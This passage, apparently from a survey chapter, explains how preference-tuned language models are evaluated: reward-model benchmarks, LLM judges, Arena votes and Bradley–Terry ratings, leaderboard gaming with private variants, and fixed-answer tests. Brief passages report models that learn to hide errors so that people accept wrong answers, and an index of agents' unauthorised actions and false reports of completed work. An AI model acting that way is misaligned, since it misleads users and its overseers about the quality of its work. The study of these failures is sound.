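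*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. On most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The prompts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, relevance and following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. A further set of prompts has many correct answers. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, the reward model should score both red and green above any wrong answer without strongly favouring either. INF-ORM-70B dropped to 76.5%. The best score in 2025 was 84.1%, from an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.5% as a prompted judge.

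Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, contains 16,038 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena and 2,555 problems with checkable solutions, each with 32 answers from the same language model. To test reward models directly as evaluators, the researchers had each one choose between the answers that visitors had seen, ranked the 20 language models by its choices, and compared this ranking with the one from the visitors' votes.

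| Evaluator | Votes predicted correctly, ties excluded | Rank correlation with voters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 0.81 |

The best reward model did almost as well as a strong prompted judge of the same year. Some of the researchers had also helped build Athene, so replication by another group would be useful. As with prompted judges, a high correlation across 20 different models does not show that a reward model can distinguish between two versions of the same model.

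### Benchmark scores and tuned models

A developer also wants to know whether a high-scoring reward model will produce a better tuned model. Frick and colleagues tested this with nine reward models. They generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, used each reward model to select preferred and rejected answers, and trained a separate model on each set of pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the tuned models.

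The model tuned with Athene-RM-70B came first, 38 points above the untuned Llama, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine tuned models scored slightly below the untuned one, though within the margin of error. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. For four of the reward models, the scores that Ghazaryan and Dönmez later recomputed show the reversal:

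| Reward model | RewardBench score | Arena score of the model tuned with it |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 89.7 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5 | 1189 |
| InternLM2-20B | 90.6 | 1173 |

The Arena scores have margins of about nine points, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, the table gives no evidence that a higher RewardBench score leads to a better tuned model.

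PPE did better, with a correlation of 0.77. But with only nine models, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and PPE searched many measures for the best predictors. Accuracy on individual votes was the most useful measure. A reward model's ability to rank the 20 language models, which is the skill an evaluator needs, had almost no correlation with how well it worked for training. A good evaluator is therefore not necessarily good for training, and the reverse may also be true.

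Malik and colleagues found a similar split for RewardBench 2. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling on seven other benchmarks, most of which have fixed answers. The scores were less able to predict the results of reinforcement learning. Among 17 reward models, those scoring anywhere between 50 and 68 produced about equally good tuned models, provided that the reward model and the tuned model came from the same lineage and had similar training prompts. Without that match, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the language model.

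Preference data that trains a good chat model may also train a poor reward model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared several ways of choosing answer pairs and used each set to train both a DPO model and a reward model. With pairs chosen by DeltaQwen, the DPO model gained 13.7 points on average over four benchmarks, and the reward model gained 10 points on RewardBench 2. With the original UltraFeedback pairs, the DPO model gained 3.7 points and the reward model gained 29.5. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) suggests a reason for such mismatches. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking as harmful, but reward errors affect training in different ways.

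A high average can also hide consistent biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave 27 models a context such as "My professor is a Hispanic man" and two continuations, one fitting a stereotype and one contradicting it. A well-known Skywork reward model chose the contradicting sentence 49% of the time overall, which looks neutral, but the rate was about 57% for race and 36% for gender. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the opposite. Models with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but not gender stereotypes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not tune models with these rewards, so the effect on finished chat models is unknown.

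### Where the labels come from

Many preference labels that appear to reflect human taste come from a language model. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected about 64,000 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then rated all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It saw the four answers to each instruction together and explained each rating. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models, so it sometimes rated its own answers. A later version of the dataset, described in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), turns the ratings into pairs for DPO, with the highest-rated answer as preferred and one of the other three, chosen at random, as rejected.

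To check GPT-4's verdicts, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with a student on 59.7% of pairs, counting ties, while two students agreed with each other on 55% to 58%. By this measure, a GPT-4 label is about as good as one person's. But when a reward model learns from thousands of people, their individual quirks partly cancel out. GPT-4's quirks recur throughout the dataset, so a reward model can learn them along with real quality. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback still predicted 66.8% of human choices across four other datasets, so it did learn something about real quality.

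Cui and colleagues also trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and several human-labelled datasets, then tuned a chat model called UltraLM-13B against it. GPT-4 judged the result, and the average win rate rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. GPT-4 had therefore supplied much of the training signal and also measured the improvement, a case of preference leakage. The researchers did have people and Claude 3 Sonnet check 266 comparisons between the tuned model and older OpenAI models:

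| Test set | Win rate according to GPT-4 | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | 61.0% | 46.3% |
| Average | 67.3% | 64.3% |

The averages are close partly because GPT-4's errors on the three sets went in different directions. Each set has only about 90 comparisons, so some of the differences may be noise. Claude, the second judge, gave an even higher average, 76.1%, which is further from the human result. The researchers report no human verdicts on the model before tuning, so the estimated size of the improvement depends on GPT-4 alone.

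Newer datasets still rely on such labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used a large language model as its annotator, and INF-ORM-70B was trained on pairs that GPT-4o had weighted by how much better one answer was than the other. RewardBench 2 also uses language models to label factual accuracy, and accepts a label when two of them agree.

### When a reward model adds evidence

The reward model that guided the tuning cannot serve as the evaluator, because its score rises whether the answers improve or exploit its errors. A different reward model is better, but only if its labels come from a different source. In the 2026 study by Tsai and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o rated the training answers, so a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from the same family of models, would be a weak check on their tuned model. With DPO, preference pairs take the place of the reward model, so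 whoever evaluates the tuned model has to trace where those pairs came from.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) trained summarisation models using one preference model, then compared them using a different, larger one, PaLM 2 Large. *EnGRICH* also tested its tuned models with evaluators that were not used in training. Using a separate evaluator prevents a model from scoring well just by exploiting the reward model it was trained on. The two evaluators may still share biases, so the new one should also be checked against human choices between answers from closely matched models.

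The training reward is still useful as a warning sign. If it keeps rising from one version to the next while an independent evaluator's score stays level or falls, the developer has probably tuned too far and should return to an earlier version.

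## Pairwise comparisons and leaderboards built on human votes

Visitors to Arena, a website where anyone can compare two anonymous models, had cast more than 82 million votes by mid-2026, according to the company. Developers cite the resulting ranking as proof that people like their models, and researchers use the votes as the standard that judges and reward models should match. Like a judge's win rate, the ranking is based on choices between pairs of answers, which omit some of the information that individual scores keep.

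### Choices and scores

Suppose a tuned model gives a slightly clearer answer than its parent on each of 80 prompts. A judge that marks answers one at a time may give both an 8 every time, so their averages are equal. A judge that sees the answers side by side may pick the tuned model all 80 times, for a win rate of 100%. The win rate shows that the tuned model is better, which the averages do not, but it doesn't measure how much better.

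Pairwise choice also requires more judgments, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing every model with one fixed opponent, or by comparing only some of the pairs and calculating ratings from the results.

An LLM judge's scores often conflict with its pairwise choices. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B score answers to MT-Bench and Arena-Hard questions from 1 to 5 and also choose between them in pairs. The scores and choices conflicted on 23.3% of pairs. This count includes pairs in which the judge gave both answers the same score but still picked a winner, which is expected when similar answers are scored on a five-point scale. Reversals, in which the lower-scoring answer won, are probably much rarer.

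The researchers also checked whether the choices were transitive, meaning that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Among groups of four or five answers to the same question, 15.2% contained at least one violation. Most violations involved ties, where the judge called A and B equal, and B and C equal, but preferred A to C.

A sensible judge could do that. If it detects only differences of at least one point, and answers A, B and C have true quality scores of 8.4, 7.8 and 7.2, then it can tell only A and C apart. The researchers also had each pair judged in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, which adds more ties.

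Their remedy averages the judge's possible scores on a finer scale and combines its probabilities from both orders. Conflicts between scores and choices dropped to 14.9%, and violations of transitivity to 4.4%. Some of that improvement follows automatically from having fewer ties. The rates could be quite different on an ordinary benchmark, because the researchers balanced their data to make every score equally common.

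### How the opponent can decide the ranking

A fixed opponent is safe only if the verdicts are roughly transitive. In this invented example, A beats B on 60% of prompts, B beats C on 60%, and C beats A on 60%. Each row shows the win rates that an evaluator would report with a different opponent, counting a model as 50% against itself:

| Fixed opponent | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
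| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C, A, B |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

Every model comes first once and last once, and more prompts would only make the evaluator more confident in whichever ranking the opponent produced.

Cycles can arise even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters care most about accuracy and rank the models A, B, C. Another third want brevity and rank them B, C, A, and the rest want warmth and rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

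The choice of opponent matters even when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose a tuned model would win 55% of direct comparisons with its parent. Against an opponent as strong as the parent, the tuned model should win 55% of comparisons and the parent 50%. Against an opponent that the parent beats 91% of the time, the tuned model should win about 92.4% and the parent 90.9%. Detecting the smaller gap takes roughly three times as many prompts. If a developer only wants to know whether tuning helped, the parent is the best opponent.

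### From votes to ratings

A leaderboard with hundreds of models cannot collect votes on every pair. Arena instead fits the Bradley–Terry model to all its votes at once. Every model has a strength β, and the fitting procedure, a logistic regression, finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Arena then rescales them to look like chess ratings:

rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

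On this scale, the expected win rate depends only on the gap between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and 1 / 1.562 is 64%.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |

Ten points can separate several places near the top of a ranking, yet a user would hardly notice the difference.

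The formula also predicts results for models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, the two rating gaps add up to 200 points, so A should beat C in 76%. This prediction fails in a cycle like the one above, where the regression would give all three models the same rating and predict 50% for each pair, although one model in each pair wins 60% of votes.

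*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard error of a rating as about 347/√n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents. After 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current rules, the 95% interval is about ±22 points. Two models with that many votes each need a gap of about 30 points before the difference is statistically clear. Detecting a true win rate of 54%, a gap of 28 points, takes about 1,200 votes per model against other models, or about 600 votes on direct comparisons between the two. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each model's position, which gives the best and worst rank the model could have, given all the models' confidence intervals.

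### How Arena works

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Votes count only if visitors cast them before seeing the models' names, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Visitors write their own prompts, so the prompts reflect real interests and change over time, unlike those in fixed sets such as MT-Bench.

Not everyone shares those interests. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's users lean towards software developers, and that one released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Prompts are also repeated. Of the prompts sent to one company's models in December 2024, 7.3% were sent again word for word the following month.

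Voters tend to choose longer and more heavily formatted answers. To separate this from the rest of a model's appeal, LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, added style to the regression:

log-odds that A wins = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in headers) + …

Further terms cover bold text and lists. The strengths β then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. The weights γ are the same for all models, whereas AlpacaEval's length correction estimates a separate effect for each one. Both corrections can treat useful content as mere length.

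LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from a later stage of the same project, gives length a weight of 0.238 and headers a weight of 0.029, each per unit of a scaled difference. One unit of extra length is therefore worth about 41 rating points and would raise the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%, while one unit of extra headers is worth about 5 points. The analysis also added emoji use and tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose.

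Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for loading time, since users may rate a good answer lower if it loads slowly.

### A company paid by those it ranks

In September 2025 Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' feedback. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so this income may not recur. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

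Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that companies can buy better ratings. Arena publishes its ranking code but only part of its votes, so outsiders can check the method but not recompute the full ranking.

Some of Arena's newer rankings do not come directly from votes. Its *Product Changelog* records the July 2026 launch of AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models based on Arena users' preferences. These rankings share the weaknesses of reward-model scores, including the risk that developers will optimise against them. In October the company added an index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and false reports of completed work by AI agents.

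### Llama 4 and the private variants

In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the Arena leaderboard. As 404 Media recounts in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because the model seemed worse than others ranked below it. The ranked version was different from the one Meta had released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena described the ranked version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the released version to the site and promised to change its rules.

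Later that month, Singh and colleagues described how, more generally, companies could test many unreleased versions of a model on Arena under code names, then publish only one. The researchers collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and identified the hidden models by asking each one who had trained it. They attributed 27 to Meta, in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 to Google. The method is approximate, since models can give the wrong answer. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

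Testing many variants raises the best score even if all of them are equally good, because each rating contains some luck and the company picks the luckiest. If the variants do differ, the company also picks a model that voters like more. The paper approximates the expected gain from N variants as

√(σ²_true + σ²_noise) × √(2 ln N)

where σ_true is the spread of the variants' true ratings and σ_noise the random error in each measured rating.

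*The Leaderboard Illusion* first estimated the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, and one of its summary boxes still gives that figure. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the estimate depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The revised simulation gives about 50 points for 20 variants, but it also depends on an assumed spread.

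With 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes each, the formula gives a gain of 18 points from luck alone, while LMArena estimated about 11. The factor √(2 ln N) is too large for small N. Using the exact value for 50 draws lowers the 18 to 14, so the two sides' estimates differ by only about 3 points.

They disagree more about variants that truly differ. If σ_true is 20 points, the formula gives a gain of about 59 points for 50 variants, or about 47 with the exact factor. About 90% of that gain would remain however many new votes were collected, because voters do prefer the chosen variant. LMArena regards this as a benefit, since a good test should help companies find their best model. But the chosen variant is the best for Arena's voters, and the Llama 4 episode shows that users elsewhere may not agree. Willison also objects that hiding the other scores encourages companies to game the ranking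 and deprives the public of information about how well those companies build models.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on Arena. Two identical copies of an eight-billion-parameter Cohere model received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. As LMArena pointed out, the confidence intervals overlap, so the result shows only that small differences in rank mean little. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap just large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

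### Unequal access to data

Companies whose models appear more often see more of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of the sampled comparisons, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, exceeded 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that large companies often have several of them.

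To test whether such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena correctly objected that no person had voted in this experiment, so it does not measure a gain on the leaderboard. The experiment does show that a model can be trained to do much better on Arena's kind of prompt, according to one judge, without a higher MMLU score.

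Ratings can also become outdated after a model is retired. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. The Bradley–Terry model can compare a retired model with a new one through shared opponents, but only if the prompts stay similar. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A multilingual model that was retired early would therefore have a rating based mostly on English prompts, while its successors would be rated on a more multilingual mix.

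### What Arena changed

LMArena maintained that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company, but it agreed to several changes. The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

| Recommendation | Rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Only the company receives the scores of unreleased variants |
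| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at once | Several variants allowed, as capacity permits |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Mostly equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Public list |

Arena also marks the rating of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This corrects for luck in the earlier votes, but companies still have the advantage of choosing among variants that truly differ. To address the Llama 4 problem, Arena requires companies to confirm in writing, for an early release on Arena, that the tested model is the one they will release, and it removes the model if the two differ.

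A rating under these rules is more trustworthy than it was in early 2025, but a reader still cannot tell whether it comes from a company's only attempt or from the best of thirty attempts.

### What a vote measures

A leaderboard measures only what its voters reward, even if its rules are perfectly fair. *Chatbot Arena* names "human satisfaction" as the ultimate metric. A vote records that satisfaction soon after a visitor has read two answers. Visitors who ask a question because they don't know the answer are poorly placed to notice that a confident reply is wrong.

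Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so competes with free voting, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That figure is hard to interpret because careful people also disagree on many open questions. But quick votes can reward mistakes, as in one example where the winning answer made up a line that Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*.

Preference tuning may make such mistakes more common, because an answer can win a comparison either by being right or by hiding its errors better, and tuning rewards both. Wen and others tested this in 2024 with people who had limited time to check answers to reading and programming tasks. After RLHF, the model was no more accurate, but people approved of its answers more often and accepted more wrong answers as correct. If this holds more widely, human votes are least reliable as a check on accuracy for preference-tuned models, which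 are the ones developers most want to compare by vote.

A judge that matches human votes can also reproduce the voters' mistakes. Suppose that on each of 100 prompts one answer is correct and plain, and the other is wrong but long and confident. Voters pick the wrong answer on 55. Judge X reproduces every vote, so it agrees with people 100% of the time but is only 45% accurate. Judge Y always picks the correct answer, and therefore agrees with people on only 45% of prompts. A developer who selects judges by their agreement with Arena votes will choose X. If X is then used to pick training pairs, tuning will push the model further towards long, confident errors, and Arena voters may well approve of its answers.

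Style control would remove some of the wrong answers' advantage in this example, because length is easy to measure. It would not remove the advantage that comes from sounding certain, and it could not identify the correct answer. That takes fact-checking, which Arena does not require anyone to do.

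## Benchmarks with fixed answers

The designers of a fixed-answer benchmark decide in advance what counts as correct. They write questions with known solutions, or a program that tests the output, and a model's score is the share it gets right. No judge is involved, so a preference for long answers or headings cannot affect the score.

### What an answer key adds and misses

On many multiple-choice tests the model does not write anything. The software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters and takes the highest, as Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes for one widely used test. Reruns therefore give nearly the same score. Guessing also earns points, so an accuracy of 55% means little with two options and a lot with ten. Evaluators can correct for this with

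(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which turns 55% into 10% on the two-option test and 50% on the ten-option one.

Other tests use a program to check responses. IFEval, for example, has 541 prompts with verifiable instructions, such as a minimum number of words. Because checking takes few resources, these benchmarks can also be large. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has 12,000 questions, which give a 95% interval of about ±0.9 points near a score of 50%, compared with ±4.4 for Arena-Hard's 500 prompts.

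An answer key cannot measure tone, usefulness or the quality of open-ended work. Zheng and colleagues asked LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations, an MMLU question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. Both answered correctly that the money supply increases, so an answer key would score them equally. When asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA repeated that the money supply increases, while Vicuna gave a more useful reply about interest rates, inflation and jobs. GPT-4 sensibly preferred Vicuna's reply but wrongly called it accurate. Vicuna had written that interest rates may go up, whereas bond purchases tend to push them down.

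Checking programs make mistakes too. In February 2025 Hugging Face rescored 3,751 models on a set of hard mathematics problems because its program had rejected some correct answers for their formatting. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average score rose by 4.66 points and that some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Preference tuning often changes how a model formats its answers, so a drop in a mathematics score after tuning may come from the formatting alone.

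### Two versions of Vicuna

Zheng and colleagues showed early on that the two kinds of benchmark can disagree. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations and another on their full collection, which had 77 times as much text. Both versions are called Vicuna-7B.

| Model | Fine-tuning text (tokens) | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B, selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
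| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | None | 47.0 | 2.61 |

The two Vicunas differ by only 0.05 on MT-Bench, far less than the test's random error, but by 9.8 points on MMLU, far more than the choice of questions could explain. A developer who looked only at MT-Bench would have concluded that the extra conversations had not improved the model, while one who looked only at MMLU would have found the full Vicuna-7B no better than LLaMA-13B, which could barely hold a conversation.

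Zheng and colleagues suggest that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly, while knowledge scores grow with the amount of data. The MMLU gain may not reflect new knowledge, though, because training on more conversations may have taught the model to handle exam questions better. More data also did not raise scores on every fixed-answer test. Both Vicunas scored 0.32 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

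### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard was for two years the best-known collection of fixed-answer tests. Papers on preference tuning often reported its tests beside AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, to show that tuning had not damaged a model's other abilities. According to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, the company's RLHF team started the leaderboard after finding published results nearly impossible to reproduce, because developers had often chosen prompts and settings that raised their own models' scores. The team therefore ran every model itself, with the same questions in the same order.

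| Version 1 (2023 to June 2024) | Version 2 (June 2024 to March 2025) |
|---|---|
| MMLU: knowledge of 57 subjects | MMLU-Pro: harder knowledge questions |
| ARC: school science | GPQA: expert-level science |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | MATH level 5: hard mathematics |
| HellaSwag: common sense | MuSR: multi-step reasoning |
| WinoGrande: common sense | BIG-Bench Hard: a mixture of difficult tasks |
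| TruthfulQA: common falsehoods | IFEval: instructions a program can check |

Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's first set of tests because models had become too capable for it, and the second set lasted nine months. According to Kearns, the leaderboard stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, when its second version had results for 4,576 models. Its creators considered it obsolete because the six tests did not cover newer reasoning skills or work by AI agents.

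No single leaderboard took its place. In February 2026 Hugging Face launched Community Evals, described in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). Each benchmark can host its own leaderboard, which automatically collects the scores that developers and others publish with the models. This system covers far more tests, and anyone can trace a score's history. But Hugging Face built the original leaderboard to run every model in the same way, and it no longer does that. Researchers who compare a tuned model with its parent can avoid the problem by running both the same way themselves.

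### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. MMLU reached that point when leading models consistently scored above 90%, as *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) recounts. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 benchmarks by comparing the highest score with the fifth highest:

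saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (highest score − fifth highest) / standard error of the difference

The index is 1 if the scores are equal and near 0 if they are clearly different. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60.

That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose the top scores on a 10,000-question test are 92% and 89%. With the ordinary standard error, R is about 7 and the index is practically zero. If the test is treated as having 100 questions, R is 0.72 and the index is 0.59. When the researchers used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five saturation bands, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

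Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping the questions secret did not prevent saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the formula calculates saturation.

Much research on preference tuning uses small models that score well below the maximum, so saturation among the best models matters less there. A test that is too easy for the newest commercial models can still distinguish between two versions of an eight-billion-parameter model. The relevant check is whether the models being compared can still score higher.

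Contamination is a different problem that occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can recall a solution it could not have worked out. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), a study of remedies, excluded 4 of its 14 candidate models after detecting contamination. LiveBench reduces the risk by adding new questions every month.

A tuned model and its parent have seen the same text before tuning, so contamination from that stage affects both scores and partly cancels when the two are compared. Contamination of the tuning data does not cancel, because only the tuned model has seen that data. If the tuning prompts include questions from a mathematics test, the tuned model can gain on that test without getting better at mathematics. Developers therefore need to search the tuning data for test questions even if they trust that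 the parent is uncontaminated.

### SOS-Bench

*Style Outweighs Substance*, which tested how GPT-4o-mini reacted to edited answers, also introduced a large fixed-answer benchmark called SOS-Bench. It combines 19 existing tests with 152,380 items in three groups:

- World knowledge has 22,550 items, including mathematics, coding and reasoning. More than half come from MMLU-Pro.
- Instruction following has 740 items, from IFEval and part of LiveBench.
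- Safety has 129,090 items, on subjects such as toxic text, social bias and attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

The researchers took three versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different set of example conversations (Tulu, Magpie or UltraChat), and applied DPO to each using pairs from UltraFeedback. Each cell below gives the score before and after DPO.

| Conversations | World knowledge (±0.5) | Instruction following (±3.5) | Safety (±0.3) | Arena-Hard, judged |
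|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Of the three models, the Magpie model improved most according to the judge, with a rise of 22.8 points in its Arena-Hard score. Its safety score rose by 5.0 points, while its world knowledge score fell by 1.8. World knowledge fell in all three models by more than chance would explain. The Magpie model's instruction-following score rose by 1.9 points, but none of the three models showed a statistically clear change on this measure.

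These gains are on different scales, so 22.8 points on Arena-Hard is not necessarily a bigger change than 5.0 on safety. The Arena-Hard gain is still large. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, moving from 18.0% to 40.8% against the same opponent means the judge would prefer the tuned model to its parent on about 76% of prompts.

Some of that gain may be preference leakage. GPT-4 rated the pairs used for DPO, and the standard judge for Arena-Hard was also a version of GPT-4.

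The fixed-answer benchmarks and Arena-Hard rank the Tulu and Magpie models in opposite order, both before and after DPO. Before DPO, the Tulu model beat the Magpie model in all three fixed-answer groups, by 7 points on instruction following and safety, but its Arena-Hard score was less than a quarter as high. After DPO, it still led in all three groups and trailed on Arena-Hard, 12.4 to 40.8.

The UltraChat row is less reliable than the others. An appendix to *Style Outweighs Substance* gives the same model an Arena-Hard score of 4.4 before DPO instead of 9.2, and a safety score of 46.8 after it instead of 48.5. If the appendix is right, safety fell by 1.1 points. The appendix also compares DPO with other tuning methods on this model. ORPO slightly raised the model's knowledge and instruction-following scores but lowered safety by 4.8 points. Every method at least doubled the starting Arena-Hard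 score of 4.4, but none improved all three fixed-answer groups.

The three groups stand for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, a common summary of what developers want from an assistant, but the tests match these qualities only loosely. A knowledge test is a weak measure of honesty because a model can know a fact and still mislead a user. The safety score also depends on the size of each test. The reported margins of error suggest that every item counts equally, and one test of social bias supplies 45% of the safety items. Another safety test, WMDP, covers dangerous knowledge and gives points for wrong answers, so a model can gain points by forgetting things. WMDP supplies under 3% of the items, so it can explain only a small part of Magpie's gain.

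The researchers also studied the earlier stage of training, which uses example conversations. Models trained on more conversations tended to score higher in all three groups, but their Arena-Hard scores did not follow this pattern. The Vicuna experiment had similar results a year earlier.

### How closely the two kinds of benchmark agree

*Style Outweighs Substance* also compared the scores of eight leading models on two fixed-answer benchmarks, LiveBench and HELM, and on Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena.

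| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Pairs of the same kind agree most, but eight models are too few to be sure. The 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9 for the bottom row and from about 0.2 to 1.0 for the second row.

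A larger comparison produced different results. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) calculated how well several benchmarks reproduced Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models. The last column below shows the result of the same calculation on the paper's published scores for the eight models that Arena ranked highest.

| Benchmark | Scored by | Rank correlation, all 23 models | Top eight only |
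|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Program | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Arena-Hard | Judge | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| MixEval-Hard | Mostly an answer key | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Judge | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Over all 23 models, a program that checks whether answers obey simple instructions matched the voters' ranking as well as the best judged benchmark. A benchmark therefore does not need a judge to agree with people. Among the top eight models, both judged benchmarks did better than the two without judges, as the first comparison would suggest, though these figures are just as imprecise.

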